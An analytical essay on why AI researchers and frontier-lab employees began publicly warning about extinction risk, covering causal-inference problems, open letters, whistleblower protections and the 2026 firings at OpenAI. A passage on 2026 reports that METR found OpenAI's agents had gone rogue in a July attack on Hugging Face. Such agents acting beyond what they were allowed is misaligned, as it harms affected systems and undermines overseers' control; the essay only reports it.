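Even if Turing laureates' statements predicted their students' statements better than the reverse, that would be weak evidence of influence. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which nobody influenced anybody, and one person's behaviour still predicted another's better than the reverse. This can happen when the supposed influencers differ systematically from the people they supposedly influence, as laureates do from their students.

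Investigators can also make the opposite mistake. If a few language researchers start to voice worries and their friends copy them, an investigator will find that language researchers spoke more often than others. She may attribute this to their knowledge of GPT-4 when most of it was imitation. Shalizi and Thomas found in another simulation that a trait with no effect on behaviour can still strongly predict it, only because the behaviour spreads among people who share the trait.

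*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes a related problem: people who know each other also tend to share surroundings. For example, two of Hinton's former students might work for companies that let them try a new model months before its public release. They would then become alarmed at about the same time, for the same reason, without having spoken in years.

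### The reflection problem

Colleagues who are not famous can also influence one another, as in the example of the nine researchers, where most of the followers needed each other's support. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, showed how hard it is to measure this. A simplified version of his model is:

y = βȳ + γz

Here y is the chance that a researcher speaks, ȳ is the average chance in her group, and β is the strength of her colleagues' influence. The last term represents a direct cause, where z is how much GPT-4 impressed the group, from 0 to 1, and γ is how strongly that makes people speak. Averaging the equation over the group gives ȳ = γz/(1 − β).

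Now take a group that GPT-4 impressed as much as possible, so that z is 1, and in which 40% of people speak.

| Colleagues' influence (β) | GPT-4's direct effect (γ) | Share who speak if z = 1 | Share who speak if z = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 40% | 20% |

When β is 0, people ignore one another. When β is 0.75, only 10% would speak if they ignored one another, and mutual encouragement brings in the rest. The observable result is the same in both cases. Studying a second group half as impressed by GPT-4 doesn't help tell them apart, because all three rows again show the same result.

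Manski called this the reflection problem. The group's average reflects its members' behaviour, so an investigator who finds that the two move together learns little about why. He also showed that the investigator needs to know beforehand whose behaviour each person looks to. For an AI researcher, this could be colleagues in the same department, others in the same subfield or a few hundred people followed online, and an investigator can't tell which from data on who spoke.

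The difference between the rows matters a great deal to an organiser. *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions* (Manski, 2000) gives the example of a school that tutors some of its pupils. The tutoring also helps the other pupils if pupils do better when their classmates do better, but not if classmates get similar results only because they share a teacher. Similarly, an organiser who wins over one professor may also win over several of her colleagues, or only the professor.

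The reflection problem, the difficulty of telling who influenced whom within a group, affects the people who spoke later more than the first to speak. Hinton's warning on 1 May can't have been a response to a postdoc who first spoke on 20 May, and the dates of other statements could likewise rule out some lines of influence. But the Center for AI Safety published more than 350 names at once, so its list doesn't show the order in which people signed or which of them knew about the others.

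### A study that could do better

An investigator with a year and some assistants could make real progress on this question. She would begin with a few thousand people who published in machine learning in 2022, chosen regardless of what they later said. For each one, she would search open letters, talks, podcasts, papers and old social media posts for the earliest public statement that AI might cause extinction. The assistants who date the statements shouldn't know who had worked with Hinton, because they might then read a vague remark by one of his former students as a warning.

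She would then separate Hinton's close colleagues from distant ones, using ties that existed before ChatGPT, and compare how often each group made first statements before and after 1 May 2023. Everyone had access to ChatGPT, so a larger rise among the close colleagues would be some evidence of his influence. Bengio's colleagues would need a separate comparison starting in late March.

The results could still be hard to interpret. For example, 4% of close colleagues might make a first statement in April and 12% in May, compared with 2% and 6% of distant colleagues. The close group's rate would rise by 8 percentage points and the distant group's by only 4, which would suggest influence. But both rates would triple, which would suggest a common shock that multiplied each group's existing rate. The investigator would have to justify measuring either absolute or relative change before she saw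 the data.

She could check whether close colleagues react more strongly to news about neural networks in general. GPT-4 came out almost seven weeks before the news of Hinton's departure, so if the same gap between the groups opened in mid-March, its reappearance in May would be little evidence of his influence. She could also adapt a method that Shalizi and Thomas credit to Felix Elwert and Nicholas Christakis, who compared a possible influencer with someone equally similar to the person being studied who could have had no influence. Her comparison group would be former students of equally eminent deep-learning professors who said nothing about extinction that spring. LeCun's students would be unsuitable because he was telling people not to worry.

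Close colleagues may also have known the arguments better beforehand, and at Harvard the people who were new to them changed their views most. If most distant colleagues were new to the arguments, Hinton might have persuaded more of them than of his former students, and comparing the two groups would then understate his influence.

A bigger weakness is that distant colleagues could also read Hinton's warning in the New York Times. It may have made speaking safer for everyone in the field by the same amount, in which case the comparison would find no difference even if the effect was large. The investigator should therefore also compare researchers by how much they risked by speaking. If the warnings mainly reduced the risk to reputation, first statements should have risen more among assistant professors than among equally worried tenured professors. If researchers spoke mainly because GPT-4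 frightened them, tenure should have mattered less.

A researcher would still need to ask the signatories what moved them, as Struckman and Kupiec did for the pause letter. At their response rate of 26%, writing to all 350 signers of the extinction statement would yield about 90 replies. It would help to ask when each person first took the risk seriously, whom they told, what had kept them from saying it in public, and which names the invitation mentioned. After more than three years, an email or lecture slide from 2022 would be better evidence than a confident recollection. The researcher should also ask people who declined to sign, since signers alone can't show whether the names made a difference.

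Manski recommended running experiments as well as asking people how they see their own interactions. The organisers of the next open letter could run one by putting Hinton's and Bengio's names in the subject line of a random half of their invitations, then comparing how many people in each half signed.

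## Has it become cheaper for people inside AI companies to speak?

An employee who warns that AI could cause extinction usually risks more than a professor does, because the warning may embarrass her employer. Hinton avoided this problem by leaving Google before speaking out, but few people who build AI are as close to retirement as he was.

Since 2024 it has become much easier for employees to say publicly that AI could kill everyone, and by September 2026 senior researchers at Anthropic were doing so under their own names. Criticising an employer's conduct or telling outsiders what is happening inside a company doesn't seem to have become much easier. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute over how they had handled sensitive information.

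### Thirteen people in June 2024

Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to let their staff criticise them. The thirteen signers were current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to The Hill, they wanted companies to stop making agreements that forbid criticism about risks. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation. They accepted that employees should try this channel, once it existed, before going public.

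Seven of the thirteen signers gave their names. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, and the only current employee who signed by name worked at DeepMind. The other six named signers had already left the companies they were warning about. One of them, Ramana Kumar, had signed the 2023 pause letter while still at DeepMind.

Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The four OpenAI employees might not have signed it without a laureate's support, but even with that support they didn't feel safe enough to give their names.

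Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI agreed in response that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline". A company hotline meets only part of the request, because the signers had complained that confidentiality agreements let them take their concerns only to "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

### What Hinton could not offer them

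To the social penalty in the model of Bursztyn and colleagues, an employee has to add the chance of losing her job, p, multiplied by what she would lose with it, L. She speaks if

satisfaction > social penalty + p × L

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineer will receive $3 million in shares if she stays at her company, and she thinks a public warning carries a 5% chance of dismissal. Her expected loss from speaking is $150,000. Hinton's example might reduce the social penalty to zero, but it would not change that financial loss. If the shares then double in value, her expected loss also doubles, even though the social penalty has not changed.

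Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. Employees who hold shares could therefore have more financial reason to stay quiet than they did in 2023, even though extinction risk has become a more respectable subject.

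Contracts can make it more expensive to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and under its terms those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting to forfeit shares that he said made up most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported the terms, Sam Altman apologised. OpenAI told former employees they would keep their shares and released most of them from the promise.

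This made a difference to people who had left. In 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to let them join the argument in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which they accused of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Fortune reported that several of them then signed an open letter about the same issue, including Steven Adler and Girish Sastry, whose names had not been on the 2024 letter. Under the old terms, they might have had to give up their shares to sign.

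OpenAI gave up only its ban on disparagement, which had covered criticism based on public facts. Its confidentiality agreements still forbid employees to reveal what only insiders know. An employee can say that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, but she can't describe the unreleased model that convinced her. Hinton's support makes her opinion more respectable, though outsiders still can't check the evidence behind it.

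Companies can also restrict what their researchers publish. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of human-level AI, and that the communications and lobbying teams had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

A researcher known for talking may also have trouble moving to another AI company, because only a handful train the most powerful models and all of them have secrets to protect. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a warning that the world was "in peril". He may have worried less about his next job, since he said he hoped to study poetry. Landymore complained in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Sharma's letter was short on specifics. Confidentiality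 might explain that, or Sharma may have preferred to write that way.

### A law for reports, not for posts

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of frontier AI to retaliate against employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if those employees report a catastrophic danger. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to act on them. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026.

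The California law gives employees a protected route to a regulator, which is part of what the thirteen signers wanted. But it was not written for employees who post on social media that AI could kill everyone or discuss an incident with an outside researcher. Engineers who train models but have no responsibility for safety may not qualify either, although other employment laws might protect them. The law is therefore most useful for secret reports about specific dangers, and the pioneers' example for public statements of opinion.

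### Two employees, then more than a thousand

In October 2025, Hinton and Bengio signed a much more demanding text, the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public supports it. The Decoder reported that the statement named human extinction among the dangers. Russell said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense", because it would only require adequate safeguards. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reports that Bengio added a comment beside his signature, saying the public should have "a much stronger say" in such decisions.

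SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that signers of the 2025 statement included two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. The 2023 extinction statement had at least 58 signers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind within a day. SiliconANGLE may not have found everyone, but the gap is very large. The 2023 text made no demands, and the chief executives of all three companies signed it. An OpenAI employee who signed in 2025 was asking governments to stop her employer from doing what it had set out to do. The pioneers' names were evidently not enough to persuade many employees to sign such a demand.

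"Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatories, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that all the signatories worked at companies building frontier AI, so Hinton and Bengio could not have been among them.

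The "if" made the letter much easier to sign, because an employee could support it while believing that her company should continue at full speed for now. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. So did Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start his own company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a statement in which OpenAI endorsed the idea and said that the world might "at some point in the future" need to pace the rate of progress.

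For staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, signing was hardly dissent, and may even have been a way to agree with their leaders. An employee took more of a risk if she signed before she knew that her company's leaders supported the letter, but the list of signatories doesn't show who did so.

Most of the signers committed themselves before they could see how the public would react. Willison (2026) gave the number of signers as 1,324 in early August, and Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who had signed, later put it at 1,386. About four-fifths of the people in her count were on the list at launch. If the letter's publication had set off a large cascade, many more people would probably have joined after seeing more than a thousand colleagues and several company leaders on the list.

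### How many hid their names?

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the day it came out. It had 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones, so about 24% hid their names. Among the five current employees who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024, four had done so, or 80%.

| Case | Insiders who spoke | Anonymous | What Hinton and Bengio did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | 13 current and former employees | 6 | Endorsed it |
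| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | 2 current employees, by SiliconANGLE's count | None known | Signed it |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 1,134 current employees | 267 | Could not sign |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Coxon and at least 3 serving colleagues | None | No known part |

I think the fall from 80% to 24% reflects a real change, but I wouldn't put much weight on its size. If one more of the five people in 2024 had been named, the first figure would have been 60%. The letters' requests also differed, since the 2024 letter asked companies to give up legal power over their own staff, while the 2026 letter asked the government for something that several company leaders also wanted.

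Offering anonymity also changes who signs. Suppose 100 employees sign a letter by name, and the organisers then allow anonymous signatures, which adds 50 people who had been too frightened to sign. The anonymous share rises from zero to a third, although nobody has become more afraid. The 2023 extinction statement listed only named signatories, but that doesn't mean nobody was afraid at the time.

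Neither percentage includes people who didn't sign. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang guessed that the signers were about 8–10% of all employees at the frontier companies. The rest would include people who were afraid, people who weren't worried and people who thought the letter was a bad idea.

Still, it is curious that 267 people hid their names on a letter that Amodei had signed. They may have worked, or hoped to work, for companies whose leaders were less keen on the letter. They may also have wanted to avoid online harassment. If the share of signatories who hid their names was as high at Anthropic as at companies whose leaders hadn't signed, fear of their current employer would be a poor explanation.

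### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Coxon was not famous when he resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on social media that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that staff at OpenAI had not understood what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic had but were locked in a race.

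Other people had resigned with similar warnings, but Coxon's case was unusual because, as Nolan reported, people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or making it reliably do what people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause extinction. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

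Marks wrote that at Anthropic, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is nearly the opposite of the hypothetical department whose senior members might take a worried colleague for a crank. If he is right, a junior employee at Anthropic who says that AI might kill everyone is agreeing with the people who decide her promotion. The company later listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in its investor prospectus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

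Hubinger, Marks and Benton were safety researchers, and their colleagues can't have been very surprised by their views. So their statements are weak evidence that people had started to reveal long-hidden fears, but better evidence that employees could now state an alarming estimate in public. The man who was leaving made the harshest judgement, that neither company was acting responsibly.

Coxon's post also reached far more people than earlier warnings by better-known researchers. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares its more than 100 million views within days with 6.1 million for the 2024 resignation post by Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, and roughly 1 million for Sharma's post in February 2026. The state of the audience mattered more than the speaker's standing, which is consistent with Watts and Dodds's work.

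Lichtenberg thinks the audience was ready because Americans had turned against data centres during 2026, with 77% of respondents in one poll worried about electricity prices. He also raises the possibility of an "availability cascade", an idea from Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. Both ideas address why the public listened, but not why Coxon was willing to speak.

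### Why so many spoke in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether people could lose control of AI, examined the July attack on Hugging Face and described how OpenAI's agents had gone rogue. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that Coxon called METR's findings a shock and resigned days after they came out. His case is easier to explain than most of those from 2023 because he gave a specific event as his reason soon after it happened.

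The attack probably influenced the July letter too. OpenAI revealed its agents' part in it on 21 July, a week before the letter appeared. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman described the breach as the first he had felt "viscerally", and it led him to say that companies might have to pace development. The attack could therefore have frightened both employees and the executives who might otherwise have objected to the letter. But a week is not long to recruit 1,134 people at rival companies, so the organisers may have started earlier.

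Apart from any accident, employees also had reason to worry because AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building AI. The July letter was about automated AI development, and Wang said she had signed it because of the danger of speeding towards "RSI", recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. Employees see this happen before anyone else. It is a common shock, like ChatGPT in 2022, but it affects employees more strongly than outsiders.

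Some of the willingness to sign in July may also have come from practice at organising. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter asking for limits on military uses of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the letter's claim that pressure on the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The signers were trying to create common knowledge, as the Center for AI Safety had in 2023, though on a different subject.

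I think the attack best explains the timing of the 2026 statements, while the companies' support best explains why so many people gave their names. Hinton and Bengio had no visible part in the July letter or in Coxon's decision, but their warnings could still have helped by making the subject less taboo. Coxon began this research in about 2023, when laureates were already warning about extinction. He may never have worked in a place where the subject was taboo, and so would have no reason to credit Hinton and Bengio with the change.

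### Three firings at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety and had spoken publicly. Balesni had posted that he was at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and very happy to be allowed to say so.

The company had been looking for the source of a leak about the design of its models. Hindustan Times reports that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Greenblatt had worked on METR's investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for it. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak, and the three say they never shared confidential information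 with anyone outside the company.

Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang said she was told that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. She concluded that colleagues who raise concerns or work closely with outsiders "could be next" (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

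OpenAI denies this. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders said they do not fire people for raising concerns. They said they had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three described, but did not say what it was. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni's and Korbak's earlier posts slightly support the company's account, because they show that OpenAI had tolerated very blunt opinions. But the company had also fired two researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, as The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board.

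The dispute can affect colleagues even if they don't know who is right. If the engineer with $3 million in shares now thinks that speaking carries a 10% chance of dismissal instead of 5%, her expected loss doubles to $300,000. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, but according to thezvi, people still at OpenAI had not commented on the firings at all, whereas staff at Anthropic had publicly backed Coxon almost immediately.

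The uncertainty about what OpenAI allows probably does as much harm as the firings. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by people who support AI whistleblowers, pointed out that Altman had called "employee-like access" for outside evaluators a great idea less than three weeks before. An employee who hears that and then sees colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outsiders can't easily tell what is safe. The three asked OpenAI to clarify how its staff may work with such groups. Anthropic did some of this in October, when it gave METR staff access to its systems and told employees to share information with them, except in categories such as the design of its models.

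In November, more than two dozen sources spoke to Axios about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* reports that some researchers wanted to pause the training of more powerful systems, and that several workers doubted whether management took safety seriously. The employees who told Axios of their alarm spoke anonymously. They were criticising their bosses and discussing secret models, neither of which the July letter had required.

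Shaya Zarkesh spoke publicly under his own name about three months after quitting Anthropic, where he had led a research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argued that the company had sped up the race and that its distrust of competitors made cooperation harder. He wrote that "recent events" had made him feel compelled to speak, and that he hadn't fully seen his own motivated reasoning until he left. He found it deeply unsettling to think that work he had been proud of might have made the world worse, a discomfort Bengio had also described in 2023.
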